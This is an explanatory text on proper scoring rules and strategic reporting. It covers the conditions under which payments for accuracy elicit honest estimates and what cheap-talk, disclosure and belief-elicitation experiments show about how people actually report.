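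The median of the reports differs from the posterior median, which is the middle of the receiver's probability distribution for the state and the best estimate under absolute error. Suppose three people who have barely looked at a project say it is worth 0, and two engineers who have tested it say 100. The median report is 0, but a receiver who trusts the engineers may think 100 is more likely than not, which makes the posterior median 100. A sender can shift the posterior median by changing what the receiver believes, so a receiver who merely has absolute-error loss does not get the median rule's protection against exaggeration.

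## When does paying for accuracy make a reporter honest?

If the state eventually becomes known, the receiver can pay the reporter according to the accuracy of the report. With the right formula, a reporter who cares only about the expected payment does best by reporting exactly what they believe. The formula can fail if the reporter gains from the report in some other way, dislikes risk, competes for a prize or can influence the outcome.

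### Charging the reporter for squared error

Suppose an engineer has seen the project pass the technical trial, and the receiver has not. The engineer's posterior for the project's value θ has mean 62 and variance 2,176. The receiver asks for an estimate r and, after learning θ, charges the engineer (r − θ)².

The engineer now has the same problem as a squared-error receiver. The expected charge is 2,176 + (r − 62)², so the best report is 62. Reporting 100 would raise the expected charge to 3,620. The receiver can add a fixed fee to make the job worth taking, and because the fee is the same for every report, it doesn't change which one is best.

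### Savage's form

A *scoring rule* is a formula S(r, θ) for a reporter's payment when the report is r and the outcome is θ. It is *proper* if no report has a higher expected payment than the honest one, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected payment. When the report is a single number, it is honest if it equals a chosen feature of the reporter's belief, which for now is the mean.

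Take any convex function G and let the payment be

S(r, θ) = G(r) + G′(r)(θ − r).

For a given report r, this is the height at θ of the tangent that touches the graph of G at r. The tangent is a straight line, so its average height over the possible outcomes equals its height at the average outcome. A reporter whose mean is μ therefore expects to earn

G(r) + G′(r)(μ − r).

A convex graph never lies below its tangents, so the expected payment is at most G(μ). Reporting r = μ earns exactly G(μ) in expectation, so the rule is proper. If G has no straight stretches, every other tangent is strictly below the graph at μ, and the rule is strictly proper.

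With G(r) = r², the payment is r² + 2r(θ − r), which equals θ² − (r − θ)². The reporter cannot influence θ², so the incentive is the same as under the squared-error charge. For other choices of G, the payment is G(θ) minus the corresponding Bregman loss, and a dishonest report lowers the reporter's expected payment by the Bregman loss between r and μ.

For a yes-or-no event, every proper rule gives expected payments that are tangent lines to a convex function. Each report fixes two payments, one if the event happens and one if it does not, so its expected payment is a straight line in the reporter's probability p. Let G(p) be the height of the highest line at p. G is convex because it is the maximum of straight lines. If the rule is proper, the line for report r meets G at p = r and never rises above it, so it is tangent to G there.

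Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, prove a version of the result for reports of whole probability distributions. They trace the term "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea to Good in 1952 or earlier. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit a 1956 paper by John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the concept.

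### Paying for probabilities

Let θ be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not. The mean of θ is then the probability of the event, so a squared-error charge also elicits probabilities.

Brier proposed this charge for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He worked at the US Weather Bureau and was concerned that forecasters were "playing the system" by choosing forecasts to suit the score. His score adds up the squared differences between each category's forecast probability and its outcome, which is 1 if the category occurred and 0 if it did not. With two categories, rain and no rain, the result is 2(r − θ)², which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a forecast that was certain and wrong.

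Brier's example has ten forecasts, with an average score of 0.19. It rained three times. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would have done best by giving a 30% chance of rain every time, for a score of 0.42. Giving a 0% chance every time would have led to a worse score of 0.6, even though dry weather was more common.

A proper rule rewards reporters for saying what they believe, but their beliefs may still be poor. In a series of 85 forecasts that Brier reports, it rained only half the time when the stated probability was 80% or more.

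Another common choice is the *logarithmic rule*, which pays log r if the event happens and log(1 − r) if it does not. It comes from G(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p). A reporter who gives an event zero probability loses an infinite amount if it happens, whereas the loss under squared error is at most 1. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses squared error (Brier's score), and Metaculus uses the logarithmic rule.

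### A 70% event

Suppose a reporter believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening. The table gives the expected penalty for several reports under three rules:

| Report | Squared error | Absolute error | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Suppose a reporter believes an event has a 70% chance of happening and reports a probability r. The expected squared error and the expected logarithmic penalty are both lowest at r = 0.7. The expected absolute error is 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r, or 0.7 − 0.4r, which is lowest at r = 1. A reporter penalized by absolute error should therefore report 1 for any event more likely than not, so the receiver can't tell a 51% chance from a 99% chance.

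The reporter is giving the median of θ, which is 1 when the event has a 70% chance. The same happens with other quantities. An engineer who has seen the project pass, and whose penalty is the absolute error, reports the median value of 100 rather than the mean of 62. The engineer is not lying, but a receiver who takes the figure for a mean will overestimate the project's expected value by 38.

The choice between proper rules can also matter because, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, two proper rules may rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose an event has a 5% chance, one forecaster says 0.1% and another says 12%. The first has the lower expected squared error, because 0.1% is closer to 5%. But under the logarithmic rule, the first forecaster's mistake adds about five times as much expected loss as the second's, because the event is fifty times as likely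 as the first forecaster said.

### Paying for a whole distribution

A receiver who wants both the mean and the median can ask for the reporter's full probability distribution, but squared error is not enough to elicit it. Fishkov and colleagues note that squared error is proper for distributions but not strictly proper, because it uses only the mean. The engineer could report that the project is certain to be worth 62 and pay the same charge as for an honest distribution.

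Gneiting and Raftery show that adding the reported variance to the squared error, which may seem a natural way to reward precision, makes things worse. The reporter can avoid the added penalty by reporting a variance of zero, and so does best by falsely claiming certainty.

The *continuous ranked probability score* does work. For every threshold t, it charges the squared error of the reported probability that the state is at most t, then adds up these charges over all thresholds. If the engineer reports an honest distribution, the expected charge is 23.2. If the engineer claims to be certain of a single value, the charge is the absolute error, so the best value to report is 100, with an expected charge of 38. The engineer therefore does better to report the distribution, from which the receiver can work out whichever feature it needs.

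### When the reporter also wants a high estimate

Now suppose readers take the report at face value, and the reporter gains k for each unit of their estimate. The reporter also pays w(r − θ)² once the outcome is known. With a posterior mean of μ and a posterior variance of σ², the reporter expects to earn

kr − w[σ² + (r − μ)²].

An extra unit in the report gains k and adds 2w(r − μ) to the expected charge. These are equal when

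r = μ + k/(2w).

With k = 1 and w = 0.025, the engineer reports 82 instead of 62. The overstatement is k/(2w) whatever the reporter believes, so a reader who knows k and w can subtract it, as with costly lies. A trusting reader's estimate is too high by that amount every time.

The receiver can reduce the overstatement by raising w, but an honest reporter then pays more for unavoidable errors. To reduce the overstatement to 1, w must be 0.5. The engineer's expected charge for reporting 62 would then be 1,088, so the receiver would need to offer a much larger fixed fee. Deducting kr from the payment is cheaper and cancels the gain from exaggerating, but the receiver can do this only if it knows k.

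Squared error is particularly weak against small distortions. For the 70% event with w = 1, reporting 80% instead of 70% adds only 0.01 to the expected charge, so a reporter who gains 0.002 for every percentage point added to the report will report 80%.

### Risk aversion

The proof of propriety also assumes that the reporter cares only about the average payment. Suppose the payment is 1 − (r − θ)² and the reporter's utility is its square root. For the 70% event, an honest report pays 0.91 if the event happens and 0.51 if it does not. A report of 0.65 pays about 0.88 or 0.58. Its average payment is slightly lower, but the two payments are closer together, which a risk-averse reporter likes.

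The best report maximises

0.7 √(1 − (1 − r)²) + 0.3 √(1 − r²),

and is about 0.65. In the same way, a belief of 0.9 becomes a report of 0.83. A belief of 0.5 stays at 0.5, because that report already pays the same whatever happens.

If the reporter has other wealth that is large compared with the payment, the distortion almost disappears. But it can become much worse if the reporter's other wealth depends on the event. A project manager who will get a bonus if the project succeeds can use the scoring rule as insurance, by reporting a low chance of success and collecting more if it fails. For a belief of 0.7 and square-root utility, the best reports are:

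| Reporter's other wealth | Best report |
|---|---|
| None | 0.65 |
| 10, whatever happens | 0.70 |
| 1 if the event happens, otherwise none | 0.58 |
| 4 if the event happens, otherwise none | 0.48 |

In the last row, a reporter who thinks the event is likely reports that it's unlikely. Shrinking the payments doesn't solve this problem. If the reporter will be four times as rich when the event happens, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them in that case. The report approaches 0.35/(0.35 + 0.3), or about 0.54, as the payments approach zero.

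### Paying in lottery tickets

Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, remove the effect of risk aversion by letting accuracy determine the chance of winning a fixed prize. After the outcome is known, the receiver draws a number uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum M. The reporter wins the prize if the loss is below this number, so a loss of L gives a 1 − L/M chance of winning.

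Because there are only two possible payments, the reporter's expected utility rises linearly with the chance of winning, however much they dislike risk. The best report therefore minimises the expected loss. For the 70% event, with squared error and M = 1, an honest report wins with probability 0.79, compared with 0.70 for a report of 1. The receiver could elicit a median by using absolute error instead.

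The proof in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2010), an earlier version of Hossain and Okui's paper, requires that the loss never exceed M. The engineer's example shows why. The project is worth between 0 and 100, so the squared error can reach 10,000. With M = 10,000, a report of 62 has the best chance of winning, about 0.78. With M = 1,000, a report of 62 can never win, because its squared error is more than 1,000 for every possible value. A report of 100 wins if the project is worth 100, which has probability 0.6, so the engineer reports this most likely value instead of 62.

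Lottery payments do not help when the reporter has a bet or bonus that depends on the event, because the prize may be worth more to them in one outcome than in the other. Hossain and Okui cite Karni and Safra's proof that no scoring rule can elicit the probability of an event in which the reporter has a stake unless the receiver knows the reporter's utility function completely.

Honesty is also only slightly better than a small distortion. A risk-averse reporter who still says 0.65 lowers the chance of winning from 0.79 to 0.7875. People may not notice such a small difference. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson's *Belief Elicitation* found error rates above 40% among participants who had clear information about these incentives.

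### Prizes for the best forecast

A proper rule can stop encouraging honest reports if the receiver uses it to rank forecasters and rewards only the winner. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 70% chance, and the one with the lowest squared error gets a prize. If all ten say 0.7, they share it. If one says 1 instead, that forecaster wins the whole prize with probability 0.7, despite having a higher expected squared error.

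*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyses such contests when forecasters have different private information. Suppose the state is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and each forecaster sees the state plus independent normal noise of variance 1. An honest forecaster reports the posterior mean, which is half the signal, so someone who sees a signal of 2 forecasts 1.

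The model has so many forecasters that a winner must be almost exactly right and share the prize with everyone else who is. At the honest forecast, a small change hardly affects the chance of being right, because the forecaster's probability density is flat at its peak. But moving further from the prior mean of 0, where most forecasts cluster, reduces the number of rivals who would share the prize. The forecaster therefore gains by exaggerating.

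If the precision of the prior is ν and the precision of the signals is τ, where precision means one over the variance, the weight on the signal in equilibrium is

C = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / (2ν).

An honest forecast gives the signal a weight of τ/(τ + ν), which is always smaller than the contest weight. In the example, the contest weight is 0.62 and the honest weight is 0.5, so a signal of 2 leads to a forecast of 1.24 instead of 1. A reader who assumes the contest forecasts are honest has an expected squared error of 0.53 rather than 0.50. A reader who knows about the contest can multiply each forecast by 0.81 to recover the honest one.

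### Forecasting for a reputation

Forecasters may also want employers and clients to think that they are well informed. This gives them the opposite incentive, at least when they do not know how good they are. Suppose the market expects honest forecasts. When it sees a forecast of 1, it doubles it to recover the signal of 2, and later judges the forecaster by how close that signal was to the state. A forecaster with a signal of 2 expects the state to be 1, so would rather have the market believe that the signal was 1, and therefore reports 0.5.

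If forecasters behave like this, the market will stop expecting honesty. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no equilibrium reveals the signals fully, because if the market could recover a forecaster's signal, the forecaster would always want to imitate someone whose signal was closer to the prior mean. In one equilibrium, forecasters reveal only whether their signal is above or below 0. The receiver then estimates 0.56 or −0.56, so the forecasters' desire to look accurate raises the remaining variance from 0.50 under honest forecasting to 0.68.

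Forecasters would report honestly if the market could commit to judging them only by the size of their errors. But once it had honest forecasts, the market could learn more about talent by inferring the forecasters' signals and comparing them with the state. It would therefore be tempted to break its promise to ignore this information, just as a receiver would be tempted to break a promise to make less use of a report.

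Forecasters who do know their own ability have a reason to exaggerate, because better-informed people tend to hold views further from the prior mean. Many forecasters probably care about both contests and reputation. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, combine the two motives and find that forecasters exaggerate when the contest matters more and are cautious when reputation does. The motives cancel exactly at only one relative weight. Under the payoffs in their model, that weight depends on the precision of the prior and the signals, so the same forecaster could be honest about one quantity and not about another.

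Honest forecasts stay closer to the average than the state does, because an honest forecaster allows for noise in the signal. In the example, honest forecasts have a variance of 0.5 and the state has a variance of 1. So forecasts close to the average don't by themselves show that a forecaster is being cautious to protect a reputation. A better test is whether the errors can be predicted from the forecasts. They can't when forecasts are honest, but in a contest high forecasts tend to be too high and low ones too low.

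### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts sometimes affect the state, as when a firm advertises more after a good sales forecast, but Ottaviani and Sørensen assume in their main model that they can't. Suppose expected sales are 60 plus a quarter of the forecast. A forecaster charged for squared error says 80, because that makes expected sales 60 + 20 = 80. The forecast is right on average, although expected sales would have been only 60 after a forecast of zero.

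Influence is more harmful when some outcomes are easier to predict than others. Suppose the receiver funds a project only if the engineer gives it at least a 50% chance of success. The engineer believes the project has a 70% chance of success if funded and no chance otherwise. An honest report of 70% has an expected squared error of 0.21. If the engineer reports 0%, the receiver rejects the project, it fails, and the forecast is recorded as perfect, with a squared error of zero. The engineer therefore gets a better expected score by stopping a good project, even though the scoring rule is strictly proper.

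The receiver could pay only for forecasts about funded projects, but this creates the opposite problem. Suppose the payment is 1 minus the squared error. An engineer who thinks a project has a 20% chance of success earns nothing by saying so, because the project isn't funded. Saying 50% gets the project funded and earns 0.75 whether it succeeds or fails.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Every rule here pays according to θ, so the receiver cannot use one when θ will never be known, such as when θ is what a rejected project would have been worth. Forecasts about the distant future have a similar problem, because the reporter may not expect to be there to collect the payment.

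A squared-error charge can elicit an honest report even when it is based on an imperfect measurement. Suppose an audit gives the project's true value plus an error that averages zero whatever the true value is. The reporter's mean for the audit figure is then the same as their mean for the true value, so that mean is still their best report. If the audit instead overstates values by 5 on average, the reporter will report 5 more than their mean for the true value. A charge for absolute error would elicit the median of the audit figure, which may differ from the median of the true value even if the audit error averages zero.

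### Paying for effort

So far the reporter has already had the evidence. If gathering it takes work, the payment must also make the work worthwhile. Under Savage's form, an honest reporter expects to earn G(μ), where μ is their mean when they report. Evidence spreads the possible values of μ around the prior mean, μ₀. Before gathering it, the reporter expects to gain

E[G(μ)] − G(μ₀).

This gain is zero if G is linear over the range of possible means, and it grows as G curves more sharply there. With a charge of w times the squared error, the gain is w times the reduction in residual variance. The technical trial reduces that variance by 841, so with w = 0.1 the engineer will run the trial only if it costs less than 84.1.

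Rules that pay between 0 and 1 can differ greatly in how well they reward effort. Suppose an event has a prior probability of ½, and studying it will change the reporter's probability to 0.4 or 0.6. If the payment is 1 minus the squared error, studying raises the expected payment from 0.75 to 0.76. If the rule instead pays 1 when the report is on the correct side of ½ and 0 otherwise, studying raises the expected payment from 0.5 to 0.6. This gain is ten times as large because the second rule's G, the expected payment for an honest report, has a sharp corner at the prior probability of ½.

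The second rule is proper but not strictly proper, since it pays the same for 0.6 as for 0.9. The receiver can make a strictly proper rule by putting a weight of 0.9 on the second rule and 0.1 on squared error, and this combination still rewards the study with 0.091. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Hartline and colleagues (2020) look for the rules that most reward a forecaster's effort, and find that the quadratic rule can be very far from the best.

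*Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) studies a forecaster who predicts tomorrow's flip of a biased coin and can pay to flip it as often as they like today. Suppose every bias is equally likely at first, each flip costs 0.001, and the forecaster chooses the number of flips in advance. Under squared error, the first flip raises the expected payment by 0.028, but the tenth by only 0.0013, and the forecaster buys 11 flips. Doubling the payments raises the number of flips only to 16, because each flip adds less than the one before.

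## Do people estimate and report as the theory predicts?

In experiments, people usually respond to incentives in the direction the theory predicts, but often not by the predicted amount. Biased senders convey more information than they would in equilibrium, and many receivers are too generous to senders who stay silent. Even when a proper scoring rule makes honest reporting optimal, people often misreport probabilities that the experimenter has just told them.

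### Biased senders and trusting receivers

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, which became a journal article in 2006, had students at UCLA play a cheap-talk game. The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, each equally likely. The sender saw it and sent one of these numbers as a message, or let the computer pick at random from several. The receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The receiver's payoff in points was

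110 − 10 × |a − θ|^1.4,

and the sender's was the same with θ + b in place of θ. The three main sessions had 28, 32 and 32 students and lasted 20 to 31 rounds. No two students met more than once, so nobody could reward or punish a partner for past behaviour. After every round, both players saw the state, the message and the estimate.

The table shows the correlations between the state, the message and the estimate. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities have a perfect increasing linear relationship, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Each cell gives the correlation predicted by the most informative equilibrium, followed by the observed correlation.

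| Bias | State and message | Message and estimate | State and estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 / 0.39 | 0 / 0.54 | 0 / 0.21 |

Every correlation falls as the bias grows, as Crawford and Sobel's model predicts. But even with a bias of 4, where the only equilibrium is babbling, the students sent informative messages and relied on them.

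With the two middle biases, messages were more informative than predicted, yet estimates followed the state less closely. Some senders told the truth and others exaggerated, while some receivers believed messages and others discounted them. Estimates were too low when receivers discounted truthful messages and too high when they believed exaggerated ones.

Receivers lost points by trusting the messages. With a bias of 4, a receiver who ignored every message and always chose 5 could expect 71.6 points, and a skilful receiver could have earned more because the messages carried information. Receivers actually averaged 65.8. Senders averaged 36.9, compared with 29.5 in equilibrium. Average earnings across both roles were 51.4 points, close to the predicted 50.5, so anyone who looked only at this average would have wrongly concluded that the students were playing the equilibrium.

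### Does it matter that the payoffs were not quadratic?

Cai and Wang raised the error to the power 1.4 instead of squaring it. With a squared penalty and a bias of 4, a sender could have lost 1,330 points in one round and had little hope of recovering.

This penalty lies between absolute and squared error, so the receiver's best estimate is generally neither the median nor the mean. For the project that has passed the technical trial, where the mean is 62 and the median is 100, the best estimate would be about 75.

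The exponent doesn't change the equilibrium predictions. The states that share a message in equilibrium are evenly spaced and equally likely, such as 5, 7 and 9, so the middle is the best estimate under any of these losses. The exponent doesn't explain the students' trust either. When the bias was 4 and the message was "5", the state was 1 in 44% of cases, 3 in 16%, 5 in 29%, 7 in 6% and 9 in 5%. The mean was 3.25 and the median was 3. The best whole-number estimate is 3 under absolute error, squared error or the penalty that Cai and Wang used. Under their penalty, the best estimate would have been almost exactly 3 even if fractions had been allowed. Choosing 3 would have earned about 80 points on average, and taking the message at face value would have earned about 70.

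The three losses lead to the same choice here, so the experiment is a good test of trust but cannot show whether people naturally estimate means or medians. Testing that would require skewed posteriors and the same task under different losses.

### Later cheap-talk experiments

Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, ran a similar game with 60 Caltech students. The states and estimates ranged from 1 to 5, the bias was 0, 1 or 2, and the exponent was again 1.4. The correlations between state, message and estimate were still around 0.3 with a bias of 2, even though equilibrium messages would be uninformative at that bias.

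Practice made little difference. Cai and Wang found no clear trend over 31 rounds. Wang and colleagues found that communication moved slightly towards equilibrium over 45 rounds, becoming more informative when there was no bias and less informative when there was one.

Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, repeated the five-state game in Taiwan and found that messages revealed too much there, as they had among American students. The same participants played closer to equilibrium in a simpler game with three states.

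*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (2025) reviews 25 years of cheap talk experiments. It finds support for the prediction that people convey less information as their preferences diverge, but little or none for the prediction that they sort states into intervals. Senders tend instead to report the true state plus some amount. A receiver who knows only the sender's bias may therefore do better by estimating how much senders usually add than by working out the equilibrium intervals. This approach would fail if senders learned that receivers were using it, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether senders would learn this.

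### Do receivers notice silence?

When senders can withhold evidence but not fake it, unravelling should leave only those with the worst information silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a simple sender-receiver game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they received repeated feedback.

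Jin and colleagues also asked senders and receivers about their beliefs. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were right on average. Receivers' choices fitted their own stated beliefs, so their main mistake was in what they inferred from silence.

If receivers are even slightly less sceptical of silence than the theory predicts, a lot of information can stay hidden. For example, if the receiver estimates 20 after silence, well below the prior mean of 33, a vendor with proof that the project is worth 10 still gains by hiding that proof.

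The role of feedback suggests that disclosure will work better where buyers soon learn what silent sellers were hiding, as with a product they buy every week. Someone who chooses a surgeon or a pension may do so only once and never find out. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because its participants got feedback in a simple game, not a market.

### Rules and commitment

Commitment should help the receiver in some settings and hurt them in others. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor example, 30% of defendants are guilty and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Now suppose the prosecutor knows who is guilty and either makes claims nobody can check or has proof they can hide but not fake.

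| | Claims nobody can check | Proof that can be hidden but not faked |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment | Judge learns nothing and convicts nobody | Judge learns everything and convicts 30% |
| Commitment | Judge learns something and convicts 60% | Judge learns something and convicts 60% |

Without commitment, a prosecutor whose claims can't be checked is engaged in cheap talk, and one who can prove claims ends up disclosing everything, a result called unraveling. With commitment, a prosecutor with no proof can promise to say "guilty" about every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. A prosecutor with proof can get the same result by promising to stay silent about those defendants and prove the innocence of the rest. So commitment increases what the judge learns when claims can't be checked, and reduces it when they can.

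In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) used this contrast to test whether people understand commitment, and participants responded in the predicted directions. In slides from an earlier stage of the project, Fréchette (2017) also reported that senders gave more information to more demanding receivers, as the theory predicts. If the judge required a 60% probability of guilt, for example, the prosecutor could include only two in seven innocent defendants.

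The amount of information senders conveyed did not match the theory. Some senders showed what Fréchette and colleagues call "commitment blindness", conveying too much when information was verifiable and too little when it was not, as would be expected if they behaved as though they could not commit. In the prosecutor's case, the theory predicts that under commitment the judge learns the same amount whether or not information is verifiable, but in the experiment receivers were better informed when it was verifiable. This is a practical reason to require checkable evidence even from senders who can commit to a reporting rule.

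These results are good evidence that people understand the direction of commitment's effect. They are weaker evidence about organisations that design disclosure rules professionally, because those organisations have more time and advice than laboratory participants.

### Telling people how the scoring rule works

Hossain and Okui's version of the quadratic rule pays in lottery tickets, which makes honest reporting best even for people who dislike risk. Danz and colleagues tested whether people report more honestly when they know the details of this rule.

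Danz and colleagues showed students at the University of Pittsburgh a red urn and a blue urn and told them the chance that the computer had selected the red one. The students' first task in each of ten rounds was to report this chance, and their report affected their probability of winning $8. A report of q won with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. The students had no further evidence to weigh, so the researchers knew what an honest report would be.

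Each group had 59 or 60 participants. All groups were told that accurate reports would maximise their chance of winning, but they received different amounts of further information. The table gives the share of reports that differed from the stated chance.

| What participants learned about the rule | All rounds | Rounds where the chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 21.7% | 20.3% |
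| A verbal description | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| The chance of winning for each report, by urn colour | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |

Exact information about the incentives roughly doubled the rate of misreporting. Half of the participants who saw no incentive figures reported honestly in all ten rounds, compared with 15% of those who saw the figures without a calculator. When these better-informed participants misreported a chance other than 50%, more than half of those misreports fell between the true chance and 50%.

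A report nearer the middle is tempting because it raises the chance of winning in the unlikely case by more than it lowers it in the likely one. Suppose the chance of red is 80%. An honest report wins with probability 0.96 if the urn is red and 0.36 if it is blue, or 0.84 overall. A report of 70% wins with probability 0.91 if the urn is red and 0.51 if it is blue, or 0.83 overall. The participant's chance of winning falls by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and rises by 15 if it is blue. Someone who doesn't weight these changes by their probabilities will think 70% is the better report, though it lowers the overall chance of winning by only 1 point.

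Two further tests suggest that the incentives cause the misreporting. In one, 60 new participants started without the numbers but learned after each round what their reports had earned. Their misreporting rate rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. In the other, 162 people chose among pairs of lottery tickets with the same payoffs as the rule, without any mention of beliefs. Most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning.

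Honesty still maximises the chance of winning, so in theory the rule is incentive compatible for someone who combines the probabilities correctly and cares only about the total. Danz and colleagues argue that designers should also check whether people report more honestly when they know the incentives, and whether most people choose the supposedly best option when they see it plainly.

The distortion can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues ran an online version of an earlier experiment on gender and competition. Among participants who weren't given the numbers, men rated their chance of coming first in their group 15 percentage points higher than women with similar performance did. When participants were given the numbers, the gap was 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A researcher who gave everyone the numbers might have concluded that men and women were equally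 confident.

People who knew little about the payment may have made few errors because they trusted the experimenter's statement that honesty was best, or because they copied the number on the screen. Their low error rates therefore do not show that the payment made them honest. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon in which elaborate payment rules did not always produce better data than plain unpaid questions.

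Some experiments support the lottery-ticket rule. Hossain and Okui found that it performed better than an ordinary squared-error payment, and Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, got the same results when each participant faced only one of the two rules. A rule can improve on the ordinary payment and still distort reports, so the findings are compatible. When Danz and colleagues tried the ordinary payment, explaining it also raised misreporting, from 25.6% to 39.2% for chances other than 50%.

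Recent checks add little new data. Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original observations and confirmed the pull towards the middle. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, tried to repeat the experiment with questions about the UK National Lottery, but recruited only 8 of a planned 140 participants at a conference, far too few to support or contradict the original result.

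### What do professional forecasters report?

Outside the laboratory, researchers don't know what a forecaster believes, but some surveys ask for enough detail to check whether the answers are consistent with each other. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters and its counterpart at the European Central Bank collect both single-number forecasts and probabilities for a set of ranges (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022, *Surveys of Professionals*).

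These ranges limit what the single number could be. Suppose a forecaster gives growth of 0–1% a probability of 0.2, 1–2% a probability of 0.5, and 2–3% a probability of 0.3. If growth were always at the bottom of its range, the mean would be 1.1%, and if it were always at the top, 2.1%. The median must be between 1% and 2%, which is also the most likely range. A forecast of 1.7% could therefore be a mean, a median or a mode. A forecast of 2.4% could not be the mean or the median, and it lies outside the most likely range.

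Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, compared forecasters' single-number predictions of US output growth and inflation with the probability distributions the same forecasters gave. Most of the predictions were quite close to the centre of the forecaster's distribution. Those that were not tended to give a more favourable view of the economy than the distribution's mean, median or mode.

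So most of these forecasters behaved as if they were reporting some ordinary central value. Which one usually can't be identified from the comparison, because a forecast like 1.7% is consistent with all three.

The reason for the favourable exceptions is also uncertain. Some forecasters may gain from sounding optimistic. Others may lose more from being too pessimistic than from being too optimistic, in which case an optimistic quantile is their honest best estimate. The comparison assumes that the stated probabilities are the forecaster's real beliefs, but people may have put less thought into the ranges than into the number reported in the news.

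### Dislike of lying, limited reasoning or misunderstanding?

Senders in cheap-talk experiments might tell the truth because they dislike lying, or because they haven't thought through how the receiver will respond. Cai and Wang favoured explanations based on limited reasoning. In one of these, the *level-k* model, the simplest senders tell the truth and the simplest receivers believe them. Slightly more strategic senders add their bias because they expect to be believed, and slightly more strategic receivers subtract it. The department head and the receiver who kept adding and subtracting 20 follow the same steps, but real people stop after one or two.

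The messages of "5" when the bias was 4 fit this model well. A truthful sender says "5" when the state is 5, and a sender who adds the bias says it when the state is 1. Those two states account for 72.5% of the "5" messages. Cai and Wang could assign about three-quarters of their participants to one of the model's types. But a group in which some people refuse to lie and others don't mind lying would produce the same two peaks, so we can't tell from the messages alone which explanation is right.

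Wang and colleagues tracked senders' eye movements as the senders studied the table of payoffs. Senders looked about five times as long at the payoffs for the true state as at those for any other state. This suggests that they did not fully take the point of view of the receiver, who didn't know the true state and had to consider every possible one.

With a bias of 2, senders who paid more attention to the receiver's payoffs sent messages that were on average 0.88 from the truth, compared with 0.71 for other senders. If guilt held senders back, those who paid more attention should have lied less. Senders' pupils also widened more when they told bigger lies, which could be a sign of either guilt or mental effort. The eye movements support limited reasoning over guilt as the explanation, but only ten senders in this version of the experiment had usable recordings.

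The results from the simpler game in Taiwan also suggest errors in reasoning rather than a dislike of lying. Having three states instead of five should not weaken a dislike of lying, but it does make the game easier to think through. In Fréchette and colleagues' experiment, senders with commitment conveyed too little when nobody could check their claims, whereas a dislike of lying would have pushed them to convey more. Receivers who judge silence too generously are not lying, so their mistake must come from how they reason about senders.

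Neither account can explain why participants misreported the chance of a red urn. They had no opponent to outguess, and a dislike of lying would have made their reports more accurate. Danz and colleagues roughly divided the misreports by cause, looking at participants who saw the numbers and at chances other than 50%. About 38% of the misreports would have occurred without the numbers, perhaps because the task confused participants. The calculator's effect suggests that another 25% came from difficulty in combining the probabilities. The remaining 37% came from some other feature of the incentives, and some of these may have been made by people who understood the rule but preferred a reasonable chance of winning whichever urn it was.
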